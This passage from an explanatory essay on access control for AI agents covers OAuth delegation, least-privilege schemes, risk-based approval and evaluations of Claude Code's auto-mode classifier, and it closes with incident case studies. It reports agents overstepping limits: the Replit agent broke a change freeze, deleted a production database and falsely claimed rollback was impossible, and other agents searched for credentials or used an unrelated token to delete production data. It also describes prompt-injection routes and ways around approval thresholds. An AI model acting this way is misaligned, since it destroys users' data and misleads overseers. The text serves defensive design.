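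Longer chains are less settled. When one agent passes work to another, nested `act` fields can list the earlier actors, but services must ignore those actors when deciding on access. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a consistent way to represent who acts for whom across different kinds of token. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for preserving and checking a chain over several exchanges. Both documents are drafts, not standards.

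Proof of possession protects against token theft. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, by Fett, Campbell and colleagues, ties the token to a pair of keys. The harness signs its token request with the private key, and the authorization server links the token to the matching public key. The harness then signs a new proof for each later request, containing the time, a unique identifier, a hash of the token, the web address and the HTTP method, such as POST. The payments service rejects the request if the proof doesn't match the token's key or the address.

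The proof of possession doesn't cover the body of the request, so if the refund amount is in the body, the same proof is valid for $84 and $840. The passkey signature in *Agent Authenticator* covers the exact action. Encryption protects the amount on its way to the payments service, but a fault in the harness could change it before the request is sent, so Silverlock has the harness freeze each request before the check. Proof of possession also can't stop anyone who can make the harness sign. If an injected instruction leads the model to request a false $150 refund, the harness will sign it like any other permitted refund.

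A third standard, *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, 2023), gives developers a structured place to state the $150. It adds a parameter called `authorization_details`, which carries fine-grained data about the actions a program requests. The shop's request could specify one refund, for one order, in dollars, up to a stated amount. The payments service still has to understand those fields and enforce them. According to *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026), the standard defines no metadata to describe the types of detail, so developers on both sides have to agree on them some other way. A limit on each refund doesn't prevent a 21st refund, so the shop's gateway would have to count the refunds.

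Surapani and colleagues argue that users state tasks in ordinary language, but services have no widely adopted vocabulary for turning a task's purpose into terms they can enforce. In their view, a better token format won't solve this problem.

### Unforeseen needs and harm within the limits

Critics of bounded grants can object that nobody knows beforehand what an agent will need. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) puts this first among the difficulties of controlling agents' access. An agent may discover a resource or choose a different tool only after seeing intermediate results, so its plan is often incomplete when someone delegates authority to it. In Li's example, an agent starts with access to a test database and finds midway that it needs the production one. The work fails if the template omits something the task needs, but a template written to allow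 for everything does little to limit the agent.

Current practice suggests that people grant more access than is needed. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, cite a vendor's analysis in which cloud identities used only 1% of their permissions, and a study that found excess privileges in 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub. Li attributes the habit partly to how expensive it has been to issue fine-grained credentials for every task. Agents add to the excess when they have a choice of tools. In another study that Parkinson and colleagues cite, covering 544 scenarios, 6 of 11 agents chose an over-privileged tool in more than 30% of cases although a less privileged one would have been enough.

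A grant can also widen without anyone editing it. If a tool's operator adds a function, an agent with permission to use the tool may gain access to that function too. Surapani and colleagues want such changes to trigger a new approval.

Even well-chosen limits leave room for harm. The five false refunds in the earlier example would all go through because they fall within the refunds agent's grant, whereas a finance manager who did as well as Yan's participants would stop about three of them. The grant's $4,000 cap would still hold, however badly the attack went. Losses can also happen without an attacker, because, as Zhou and Zhang point out, a retry can repeat an operation whose outcome is unknown. If the payments service pays a refund but its confirmation gets lost, the agent might pay the customer again, and both payments would be within the limits.

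Actions that are each permitted can also do harm in combination. An agent that may read someone's calendar, location, email and contacts could infer a relationship that none of them discloses alone. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and named run-time enforcement and limits on such combinations as the two main unresolved gaps. The Trust Ratchet can close the routes the agent might use to send the inference out, but it doesn't prevent the agent from making it.

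### Reviewing the grant and asking for more

Silverlock uses logs from the enforcement points to revise badly set limits. If a permission goes unused across many successful runs, the system proposes removing it. If the same refusal keeps coinciding with failed work, the request fits the task's definition, and the resource owner supports it, the system proposes adding the permission. A person decides whether to make each change, and changes apply only to later runs. If three months of logs showed that the refunds agent never made more than 15 refunds in a night or paid more than $150 for one, tightening the template to those figures would lower the nightly cap from $4,000 to $2,250.

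A reviewer can draw the wrong conclusions from logs. An attacker can repeat a forbidden action until it looks routine, and an unused permission may exist for a rare emergency. For example, the shop might need all 20 refunds in the week after Christmas. The review also happens too late to help the run that failed.

Just-in-time credentials are meant to keep that run from failing. In Li's version, the agent asks for additional access when it reaches the step that needs it. The system checks the request against current policy and the original authorization, then issues a short-lived credential for that step alone. Routine requests go through automatically, but a person must approve those above a set level of sensitivity. A transaction token, an OAuth format that carries the history of a multi-step job, records the request, the policy applied and the credential issued.

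Silverlock doesn't allow this. A running task can never gain authority beyond its ceiling, so the agent in Li's example would have to stop, and the work on the production database would need a newly authorised task. That may waste time, but it prevents an attacker from getting a running task more access than its ceiling allows. With just-in-time requests, an injected instruction can make the agent ask for access, so the policy has to rely on facts other than the agent's stated reason. The stricter rule barely hinders the refunds agent, because its work hardly varies from night to night, but it would probably be a major hindrance to an agent that diagnoses unfamiliar faults.

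Vendors already offer parts of this. According to Biometric Update's *1Password, Keycard present tools for secure AI agent credential delegation*, once the user approves, 1Password supplies secrets to OpenAI's Codex at run time, only for that execution or session. The identity company Keycard uses token exchange to narrow access each time one agent passes work to another. Nancy Wang, 1Password's chief technology officer, calls just-in-time credentials "the only viable security model for AI-native development". The article reports the companies' claims without an independent test.

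The large cloud platforms also have some of the controls a bounded grant needs. Surapani and colleagues note that Amazon, Google and Microsoft let a deployer restrict which kinds of tool or service an agent can use, but the agent's credential doesn't record which task justifies a call.

Research systems go further, but each depends on something that can fail. Zhou and Zhang describe MiniScope, which selects permissions to cover the agent's proposed plan and so depends on how granular the available permissions are. Progent checks every tool call and its arguments, and requires approval to expand its policy. Bounded Agents keeps a session history and a budget to reject forbidden combinations of actions. Its guarantee assumes that the restrictions are adequate and that the system decides on requests one at a time.

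The field has no agreed way to score these, so it is hard to say which works best. Surapani and colleagues want tests to count false refusals, delay and the burden on users as well as blocked attacks. Zhou and Zhang add that a test should examine what unauthorised effects remain possible, since an agent that behaved well during the test may still have been able to do harm. A fair comparison with human approval would run the same tasks under both systems, which Yan's experiment did not do for firm limits.

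### Elastic least privilege

Parkinson and colleagues propose permission limits that can widen during a task and then narrow again. An agent starts with a baseline, a small set of permissions that it always holds. Its owner sets an envelope, the most it may hold without a change of policy, and the organisation's security staff list combinations of permissions that no agent may hold. The agent can lease extra permissions beyond the baseline, up to the envelope, and each lease uses part of a budget that refills over time.

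The cost of these leases per minute is

ρ = s × Σ(h × w)

where the sum covers every permission held above the baseline. The weight w reflects what a permission can change, and in the paper's example it is 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. The factor h starts at 1 and rises when the agent makes repeated requests. The factor s equals 1/(1 − φ), where φ is the share of a forbidden combination that the session has already accumulated.

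The most important combination, taken from Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", is untrusted input, sensitive data, and a channel that communicates externally or changes something. An agent with one of the three uses its budget at 1.5 times the basic rate, and an agent with two uses it at three times the basic rate. No agent can have all three, whatever its budget. The session keeps its labels after a lease ends, because the model may still have the information in its context.

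The planner, the part of the agent that chooses its actions, receives figures for how much of the budget each option would use and how much its unused permissions are using. It can return a permission early to save budget. If the budget runs out, the credential issuer withdraws all permissions above the baseline.

Parkinson and colleagues illustrate the idea with a short simulation of a coding agent. They chose the parameters to make the behaviour visible and say that the output is not an empirical result. In one task, the agent has to repair a failed build. It leases read access at 1.5 units a minute, adds write access once it has found the fault, and returns both when it finishes. It holds write access for six minutes and spends 93 units in total. Leasing both permissions for 20 minutes at the outset would have cost 240 units.

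In another task, the agent receives an injected instruction to collect private code and publish it. The agent obtains read access to eight private repositories, and the budget can't support a ninth. The agent's owner receives one request covering 22 further repositories instead of 22 separate prompts. When the budget runs out, the agent loses access to all eight, having held each for 11 to 18 minutes. The issuer, rather than the budget, prevents publication. It refuses the pull request that would have made the code public because that request would complete the forbidden combination.

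The budget does give a firm bound on how much extra authority an agent can hold over time. Between times t₀ and t₁,

∫ e dt ≤ b + r(t₁ − t₀) + Δ

where e is the total weight of the permissions above the baseline, b is the budget at the start, r is the refill rate and Δ is any extra credit the owner approves. The simulated agent has a budget of at most 600 units and a refill of 5 a minute. Without extra credit it can't exceed 900 weighted minutes in an hour, equivalent to reading 15 repositories for the whole hour. The bound holds whatever the model does, apart from a short delay while revocation takes effect, but only if every route to the systems runs through the issuer. Tools that keep credentials of their own would break that condition.

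Even then, an agent can disclose data in seconds, so the bound limits exposure rather than harm. Parkinson and colleagues would either forbid authority whose misuse nobody can undo or require approval for each use of it. They don't know whether planners will respond to the costs, and they suggest comparing agents that get no signal, an instruction to prefer low privilege, visible costs, or visible costs with an enforced budget. If visible costs alone don't change what agents choose, the scheme's value lies in its enforcement.

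Under the Rule of Two, the issuer would refuse the refunds agent's first refund because the agent needs all three capabilities. It reads untrusted order notes, uses sensitive customer records, and changes something when it pays a refund. Parkinson and colleagues allow two ways around this. The owner can approve an exception for each use, which brings back up to 20 approvals a night, or a trusted step can pass cleaned input to a separate session. For the second option, the shop could let one session read the notes and output only an order number and a reason from a fixed list. Another session, which never sees the notes, would look up the order and pay the refund. A hidden instruction could still make the first session choose the wrong order or reason, but that session would have no payments credential to misuse.

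## The case for asking a person only about risky accesses

Risk-based approval combines parts of the other two positions. Most requests go through under limits set in advance, and a person decides only the risky few. Its defenders argue that human attention is scarce, and that a person's answer matters only if she might refuse and her refusal would prevent harm that would be hard to undo. The finance manager would approve nearly all of the refunds agent's 40 reads. Asking her about them takes time and, on Anthropic's evidence, makes her less likely to catch a dangerous request later. Asking her about a $180 refund to a card that wasn't used for the order is a better use of her time, because she may know something the agent doesn't.

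Risk-based approval sends a refund to the manager if it looks unusual, whereas a bounded grant makes no use of the manager's knowledge once the run has started.

### Two AWS schemes

The Agentic AI Lens, a set of guidelines for building agents from Amazon's cloud-computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), includes two versions of this approach. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* bases the approval required largely on the kind of operation. Reads need no approval, and a low-risk write needs one reviewer. Payments, deletions and messages to outsiders need stricter approval, which may mean one reviewer, several, or confirmation through a separate channel, depending on the organisation's policy.

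AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* sorts actions by impact and reversibility. The agent takes low-risk, reversible actions on its own. Medium-risk actions also proceed without approval, but an operator is notified. High-risk or irreversible actions require explicit approval. An automatic filter removes requests that break policy before they reach the reviewer, who should see only ambiguous cases.

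Both schemes would allow the refunds agent's 40 reads, and both would probably require approval for all 20 refunds, since each is a payment the shop would struggle to recover. They differ on the message to staff, which needs approval under the first scheme because it counts as a low-risk write. Under the second, it could go out at once, perhaps with a notice to the manager.

A more important difference is how the schemes treat sensitive reads. Reading a customer's bank details changes nothing in the database, so the first scheme's baseline allows it. But nobody can undo a disclosure, so a deployer using the second scheme could rate the same read as high-risk. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) supports the stricter rating. It tested models that decide which permissions a task needs, and counted each unnecessary database-read permission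 three times because of its severity. These permissions made up 34% of one model's excess permissions, weighted by severity.

### How fixed rules sort a request

AWS combines fixed properties of a request, namely the kind of action and the resource it affects, with signals that are available only when the request arrives. These signals include how often such requests have come in, the time of day, where the request came from and any recent anomalies. For the refunds agent, the shop could require approval if a refund exceeds $150, goes to a card that didn't pay for the order, or follows more than five others within ten minutes. An $84 refund that met none of these conditions would go through without approval.

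Practitioners disagree about which property of an access to consider first. In *How should coding agents enforce approval boundaries*, a discussion on OpenAI's developer forum, one pseudonymous contributor sorts requests by operation first and target second, because both are visible in the request. The contributor distrusts sorting by expected blast radius, because the system that the rule is supposed to control would be making that prediction. The contributor prefers to limit damage with narrow credentials. Another contributor puts reversibility first, because people can manage most other risks if they can undo an action quickly.

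A deployer can rate the risk of each operation beforehand instead of relying on the agent's own prediction. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin et al., 2026) does this for a test of permission systems. It gives a weight of 1 to a reversible read or draft that affects only the user, 3 to a reversible action that affects someone else, 9 to an irreversible action that affects only the user, and 27 to an irreversible action that affects someone else or moves money. On this scale, an order lookup would probably score 1 and a refund 27.

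AWS leaves the final decision to fixed rules because a language model that rates the risk may also read the untrusted content behind the request, and hostile text there can lead it to give a low rating. For example, a customer could write in an order note that the finance team has already cleared the refund as routine, and the model might then rate the refund as low risk. AWS allows a model to suggest a rating as long as a layer of fixed rules checks it. Its second scheme writes the tiers in Cedar, an access-policy language, and AWS enforces them at the gateway before the agent can act.

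A fixed rule about an operation also holds if the agent finds a stronger credential. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested four coding agents, some of them behind a gate that refused destructive requests. One agent tried to purge a calendar, and the gate refused it seven times. The agent reported that the gate had blocked every credential it tried, including an administrator token from a backup file. Such attempts were rare. The gate refused requests in 5 of 90 steps, all by the same agent.

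Fixed rules can't express much of what people want. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examined security instructions that developers had written for Claude Code in ordinary language. An automatic classifier estimated that the product's built-in permission rules could express 16.6% of them, and a comparison with human labels showed that this estimate was too high. A permission rule can block a named file or command, but it doesn't inspect content, so it can't enforce "never commit secrets". The shop would have the same difficulty with "refund only genuine complaints".

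### Standing approvals

Even with good sorting, a reviewer gets some requests that she always approves. A standing approval, which AWS calls a persistent trust grant, lets her approve a pattern once so that later matching requests go through without asking her. For example, the finance manager might approve refunds of up to $50, to the card that paid, for any order the courier has marked as lost. She uses her judgement when she sets the pattern and no longer sees each refund, so a standing approval is in effect a small bounded grant.

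AWS wants each standing approval to cover a specific command, resource or form of parameters. Higher-risk operations should either be ineligible or need to be reconfirmed at set intervals. People should also be able to audit and revoke every standing approval. Since AWS treats payments as higher-risk, the shop might have the manager confirm the lost-parcel rule each month.

AWS says nobody should issue a wildcard approval, which covers every future operation of a type regardless of its details. If the manager approved "all refunds" after seeing a few harmless ones, she would never be asked about a refund again, even one to a thief's card.

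People often grant standing approvals. Anthropic found that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands without a prompt. It found that 5% had a rule allowing any shell command, and another 43% had one allowing an interpreter such as Python. These rules are nearly equivalent because an interpreter can run almost any program. The share of users with an allow-rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

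### Auto mode in Claude Code

In Claude Code's auto mode, Anthropic has a model review actions in the user's place, a job that AWS reserves for fixed rules. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced the mode as a research preview on March 24, and all users could turn it on from July 10. By November 12, according to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode. Sessions launched by scripts still started with manual approval.

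Fixed rules handle most actions first. They allow file reads and searches, as well as edits inside the project folder, which people can review later through version control. Auto mode also ignores users' wildcard rules for shell commands and interpreters, which would otherwise let the most dangerous commands skip review.

The remaining actions, including shell commands and calls to outside services, go to a classifier, a language model instructed to allow or block each one. A first stage gives a one-word answer and leans towards blocking. If it flags the action, a second stage reasons through the same material and makes the final decision. More than 20 rules describe what to block, such as destroying data or searching credential stores for usable tokens. The classifier also judges whether the user authorised the action, and it treats anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until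 the user says otherwise.

In an example from Anthropic, an agent hit a login error partway through a task and began searching configuration files for other tokens instead of asking the user. Auto mode blocks this because a token the agent finds could belong to a different task.

To address the danger AWS describes, Anthropic withholds most untrusted text from the classifier. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its reads. A hidden instruction in an order note therefore can't reach the classifier directly, although an agent could copy some of the note into a tool call. The drawback is that if an agent cancels a job the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the job's identifier or invented it. Anthropic accepts this partly because the classifier was worse at catching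 unauthorised actions when it received the full record. A separate check scans what the agent reads and adds a warning if the text looks like an injection.

Claude Code's auto mode involves a person later than AWS's schemes do. AWS would pause each high-risk request for a reviewer, whereas an agent blocked in auto mode usually looks for a safer method. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

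### How often the model reviewer gets it wrong

Anthropic first tested auto mode on its employees' use of Claude Code and on synthetic attempts to send data out. It later added the dangerous commands from its study of paid testers and attacks written by Apollo Research, an AI safety company. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an independent test of auto mode on tasks for managing software systems that were deliberately unclear about the permitted scope or the level of risk.

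| Test | Dangerous actions allowed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 10,000 employee tool calls | not measured | 0.4% |
| Anthropic, 52 real actions beyond what the user authorised | 17% | not measured |
| Anthropic, 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 5.7% | not measured |
| Anthropic, 1,053 commands from the tester study | 11% | not measured |
| Anthropic, Apollo Research's attacks after improvements | 7% | not measured |
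| Ji and colleagues, all actions that changed something | 81.0% | not given |
| Ji and colleagues, only the actions the classifier reviewed | 70.3% | 31.9% |

The 17% figure is the most relevant of Anthropic's own figures because it comes from real work, but with only 52 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated a vague instruction as permission. For example, when a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), the classifier counted this as consent to overwrite the shared history.

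Ji and colleagues attribute their much higher rates to a different workload and don't think they contradict Anthropic's. Their tasks include the kind of unclear permission that Anthropic says the classifier misreads. A deployer whose users write precise instructions should expect results closer to Anthropic's than one whose users write vague instructions such as "tidy up the old servers".

The tester study is the strongest evidence for auto mode. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and its block rate stayed flat as sessions got longer. It blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and adding their review would have caught only six of the 116 it missed. The study used clearly dangerous commands, however, so it doesn't show whether the classifier or a person does better when the danger depends on context.

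Anthropic's other comparisons are weaker. Among sessions its safety systems flagged, unrequested production-level harm appeared in 2.4% of those in auto mode, compared with 6.3% of those with manual approval. Users chose their own mode, so the groups may have differed in other ways. In an evaluation Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But on average only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with permission checks off, so the reviewer had almost nothing to stop. The programmer Simon Willison asked for more independent confirmation, and *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* describes a researcher's August report of defeating auto mode in small samples.

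Sharma and colleagues measured something that attack tests leave out: which unnecessary actions a permission system would allow if an agent proposed them. They took 97 harmless tasks in banking, travel, office work and team chat, and generated thousands of tool calls that the tasks didn't need. In one task, an agent has to raise a rent payment, and an injected instruction asks it to redirect a different payment to an attacker. Both calls use the same tool, so a rule that looks only at the tool's name has to treat them alike. The score for each system is

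L = (total weight of the unnecessary calls it allows) / (total weight of all unnecessary calls)

where the weights are those from 1 to 27 given earlier. Suppose a system faces one unnecessary lookup and one unnecessary payment. If it allows only the lookup, it scores 1/28, or about 0.04. If it allows only the payment, it scores 27/28, or about 0.96.

Auto mode scored 0.30, while four other systems scored between 0.08 and 0.13. A simple list of permitted tool names scored 0.36, and a list that also specified the correct value for every argument scored 0.002. The researchers wrote that last list from the answer key, so it shows how tight fixed rules could be, not how tight they would be in practice. Auto mode was the least obstructive of the five systems, refusing between 1.3% and 2.5% of 316 calls that the tasks entitled the agent to make. The others using the same model refused 5.4% to 32.3%.

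The comparison may be unfair to auto mode. Sharma and colleagues had to instruct an agent to propose each call, and it didn't always comply, so auto mode was tested on a smaller set. It also judged each call without the steps that would normally come before it, on tasks very different from the coding work Anthropic built it for. The study also doesn't settle the choice between rules and models. Permission Assistant, which also uses a model to judge each call, had the lowest of the main scores, though its lead over the other three was within the margin of error.

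Sharma and colleagues do identify one clear advantage of fixed rules, which is that the same inputs always get the same answer. In repeated identical runs, auto mode gave the same verdict on about 95% to 96% of calls, so an agent that tries again after a refusal may succeed without changing anything.

### Sorting errors and harmless-looking steps

The main objection to risk-based approval is that if the sorter mistakenly rates a harmful request as low-risk, the reviewer never sees it. Under per-access approval, even a careless reviewer has a chance to notice the request.

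Suppose the sorter sends a share s of harmful requests to the reviewer and she refuses a share r of those. The system then stops s × r of all harmful requests. If she would refuse a share r₀ when asked about everything, sorting stops more harm only if

r > r₀ / s

If a sorter misses 17% of harmful requests, s is 0.83. A reviewer whose catch rate has fallen to the 5% that Anthropic measured after 50 prompts would need to catch only about 6% of the harmful requests she sees for sorting to help. If a shorter queue restored her catch rate to the 17% measured early in a session, the system would stop about 14% of harmful requests. A reviewer as good as Yan's participants, who refused 59.6%, would need to reach 72%. Sorting is therefore more useful for a tired reviewer than for a careful one. If the sorter had the overall miss rate of 81% from Ji and colleagues, even a perfect reviewer would stop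 only 19% of the dangerous actions.

Defenders can reply that the sorter could be made more cautious. The first stage of Anthropic's classifier missed 6.6% of the real unauthorised actions, compared with 17% for both stages together, but it blocked 8.5% of harmless actions instead of 0.4%. If those rates applied to the refunds agent's 61 requests, the first stage would raise about five false alarms a night, and the full classifier about one every four nights. Five extra questions would be little trouble for the finance manager, except that she would be asleep when they arrived.

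A cautious system that can only grant or refuse access will fail some tasks by withholding permissions they need. In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, a small model trained for the job withheld a necessary permission in 21% of tasks, compared with 11% for Claude Haiku, a general model given a few examples. At comparable task completion rates, the small model generally left less risk, but it completed at most 84% of tasks, while Haiku reached 86% to 90%. The paper recommends that a security gate lean towards denying high-risk permissions. If a reviewer is available, a wrongly withheld permission leads to a question instead of a failed task.

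A deployer can also set fixed prohibitions that apply before the model judges a request. Anthropic tells organisations not to treat the classifier's settings as a hard boundary, because a developer's exception can override some of an organisation's blocks. Separate deny rules run before the classifier, and nothing in its settings can override them. The shop could forbid refunds to any card that didn't pay for the order and have a model judge the rest. This limits the damage a wrong rating can do, but only for dangers that someone foresaw and could express as a rule.

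Judging each request separately leaves another gap, because several low-risk accesses can be harmful together. If the shop asks only about refunds above $150, an attacker who keeps each refund at $150 can take $3,000 in a night without triggering a question. The shop could close this gap by also requiring approval for any refund that brings the night's total above $500. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) describes a draft protocol that similarly checks each action against budgets that change as the agent uses them.

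Totals work for money because refund amounts can be added up, but they don't help when an agent reads a confidential record, summarises it and later sends the summary to an approved address. The system would have to record the earlier read and take it into account when rating the message, as Silverlock's Trust Ratchet does by removing capabilities. Shajari leaves to future work the related problem of permitted actions by several agents combining to cause harm.

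### Authority that depends on current evidence

A correct rating can also become wrong without any change to the rules. Suppose the shop tests its agent for a month, finds no false refunds below $150 and lets the agent issue refunds that small without asking. If the model's provider then releases a new version, or criminals start a wave of false claims, the $150 rule will be based on evidence about a different model or a different kind of customer.

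Shajari proposes that an agent's authority should shrink when the evidence for trusting it lapses. The person who deploys the agent sets a ceiling on its authority. Below that ceiling, the system counts only evidence that is both valid and applicable:

E* = { e ∈ E : Valid(e) ∧ Applicable(e, X) }

Here E is all the available evidence, such as test results, and X is the current state of the agent and its surroundings. A genuine test report can stop applying when the conditions it covered change. The system works out which claims about the agent the remaining evidence supports, and the organisation's policy determines which permissions follow from those claims. New evidence can restore lost authority, but never above the ceiling.

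Shajari's example is a trading agent that is allowed to trade alone because it passed tests in normal markets. When a severe disruption begins, those tests no longer cover the conditions it trades in, although the agent hasn't changed. The system might reduce its trading limit, require approval for each trade or restrict it to recommendations. In the refunds case, the shop could lower the approval threshold from $150 to zero when it adopts a new model version, until it has repeated its tests.

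The reduction also has to apply to actions already waiting, or the system could carry out actions it would no longer approve. Each change in authority gets a new version number. If the system approves an order under version 41 and a new limit creates version 42 before the order goes out, the enforcement point rejects the order and the agent has to request approval again.

Shajari tested a prototype with a simulated broker. The prototype reduced and restored authority as the evidence changed, and it rejected outdated orders at a local gateway. The test covered one domain and no real trades. The scheme also works only if the system detects the change that makes its evidence out of date. A new model version is easy to detect if the provider announces it, but the shop might learn of a new kind of fraud only after paying the first false refunds.

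## How much damage the credential can do in production

A deployer can rarely predict how an agent will go wrong, but can usually find out in advance what its credentials would let it do. The refunds agent is supposed to pay at most 20 small refunds a night. If it holds the shop's general payments key, however, a mistake or an injected instruction could cause it to make any payment the key permits. An estimate of the possible damage should therefore start from what the credential allows and ignore what the agent is supposed to do with it.

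### Estimating the blast radius

Parkinson and colleagues define an agent's effective authority as the set of operations it can cause on particular resources at a given moment, directly or through any credential or tool within its reach. This covers more than the credentials issued to the agent. An administrator key in a forgotten file on the same machine counts. So does a token that can write to a code repository, if every change there is automatically deployed to production, because its holder can alter production without a production login.

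To turn this authority into an estimate of damage, a deployer needs to know five things:

1. which systems the credential reaches
2. which operations it allows there
3. how many operations it allows, and how much money or data each can affect
4. how long it works before it expires or someone stops it
5. whether anyone can undo the effect

Suppose the general payments key can refund any of 50,000 past orders, at an average of $60 each. (All figures for the refunds agent are invented.) The key then exposes $3,000,000, while the bounded grant exposes $4,000 a night. At one refund a second, an attacker who started using the general key at 02:00 would have refunded every order by about 16:00. If someone stopped the refunds at 06:00, the loss would be $864,000. The refunds might start failing sooner if the shop's balance ran out, but the key might also allow operations other than refunds.

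The last item on the list, whether anyone can undo the effect, often matters most. *Authorization you build*, a UT Austin lecture on agent systems, sorts effects by consequence and reversibility and gives each group a default control.

| Effect | Examples | Default control |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Reading a repository, inspecting logs | Automatic, with narrow credentials |
| Local and reversible | Editing a working copy, running tests | Automatic, with a record of the changes |
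| Shared and reversible | Proposing a draft code change | Notify people |
| External and consequential | Sending email, publishing a grade | A person approves the exact action |
| Irreversible or destructive | Deleting data, replacing a root key | Two people approve, or an emergency procedure applies |

The scheme has the same weakness as the AWS scheme that allows all reads, because nobody can undo a disclosure. If the refunds agent's orders credential can read all 50,000 orders, one leak could expose the names and addresses on all of them, and a cap on refunds would not limit that.

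### A GitHub token that opens every repository

Parkinson and colleagues give the example of a coding assistant whose GitHub credential allows far more than its task requires. A user asks the assistant to summarise the open issues in one repository, which takes two read-only tools. But the user has connected it with a classic personal access token, an older type of GitHub key, that has the `repo` scope. This token gives the assistant about 40 tools, including 16 that can make changes, across all the repositories the user can access.

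In the paper's worked example, the user has access to 50 repositories, 48 of them private. The task requires two combinations of tool and repository. If every tool worked on every repository, the token would allow about 2,000 combinations, 800 of which could change something.

The user could not have fixed this by choosing a different scope. GitHub's *Scopes for OAuth apps* describes `repo` as full access to public and private repositories, and GitHub's *Authorizing OAuth apps* notes that no scope gives read-only access to source code. A user who relies on scopes therefore can't let the assistant read private code without also letting it change that code. Within its scopes, a token can do whatever its owner can, so `repo` is more dangerous on the account of someone who administers a company's repositories than on a new contributor's.

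This excess authority enabled the 2025 attack in which a malicious issue led an agent to publish its user's private code. According to Parkinson and colleagues, a fine-grained token that could only read the one repository would have prevented the attack, so a bounded grant would have been enough. Session approval would not have prevented it, because the user would have approved an ordinary GitHub login for an ordinary task. Per-access approval would have failed for the same reason if the prompt covered only the release of the token. A prompt for each tool call might have worked if the user noticed that summarising public issues doesn't require private code. A risk-based rule could check for the same mismatch, for example by requiring approval before any private read in a session that has already read public issues.

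But the narrow token would soon be too limited. In the paper's example, the user's next task is to fix a failing build, which requires write access, and the task after that may involve another repository.

### Replit and SaaStr, July 2025

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin was building an app for members of SaaStr, the community he founded for people who run software businesses. He was using Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs software from plain-language instructions. On the ninth day, the agent deleted the production database. SaaStr puts the loss at 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles.

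The agent had direct access to production data while doing development work, which Lemkin hadn't expected. heise's *Artificial intelligence* reports that Replit used one database for preview, testing and production at the time. A credential that let the agent experiment therefore also let it destroy live records.

Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes. He says he told the agent eleven times in capital letters not to make any, and a file of standing instructions required it to show each proposed change and get permission first. After some database queries returned no results, the agent ran `npm run db:push`, which changes a database's structure, and the live data disappeared.

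The freeze might have discouraged some changes, but it didn't remove any of the credential's permissions. In posts quoted in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025), Lemkin concluded that nobody could enforce a freeze in an app like this. He added that the agent had broken the freeze again seconds after he wrote this.

The agent also told him that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback was impossible, but the rollback worked when he tried it. SaaStr writes that the false statement nearly prevented the recovery. A deployer should therefore count an effect as reversible only if a person has tested the recovery procedure and doesn't rely on the agent to describe it.

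The lasting damage was modest. According to heise, Lemkin lost about 100 hours of work, and he described the app as a demo, although its data was real. The Stack doubts that "production" is the right word for a project built so quickly, and notes that Lemkin published neither his exact prompts nor the full sequence of events. The same command would have done far more damage to a company whose customers depended on the database and that had no backup.

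A bounded grant that covered only a development database would have prevented the deletion, whatever the agent had concluded from the empty queries. Session approval would not have helped, because Lemkin would have agreed to database access at the start of the day's work. Approval of each command might have prevented the deletion if he was there to answer. He had just forbidden all changes, so any request to make one should have looked wrong, even though he couldn't tell from `npm run db:push` alone that the target was live data. Risk-based approval would have worked only if its rules classed this command as destructive.

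### PocketOS and Railway, April 2026

*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS founder Crane, describes how a coding agent deleted the company's production database in April 2026. PocketOS sells software that car-rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in staging, a copy of the system for testing changes before release.

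When the agent ran into a credential mismatch, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's systems. It looked for a token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains. The agent used it to delete the production volume and its backups in a single call that took nine seconds.

When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's account of its own earlier behaviour is weak evidence of the cause, as the false statement about Replit's rollback shows. It is easier to establish that the token could delete production storage, although neither the task nor the token's purpose suggested that this storage was at risk.

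Crane and Railway disagree about whether a safer token was available. Crane wrote that every Railway token had unlimited power and that customers had been asking for scoped tokens for years. Abdelwahab, giving Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, writes that Railway offered tokens for a whole account, one workspace or one project, and that customers could limit a project token to a single environment such as staging. Crane's token had account-wide access, and Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens didn't make the right choice obvious.

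Both accounts may be partly right. Abdelwahab lists three kinds of token that differ in where they work, but he mentions no way to restrict them to particular operations. Limiting the token to staging would have protected the production database. But a token for managing production domains might still have been able to delete production storage, which is the kind of access Crane wanted to restrict.

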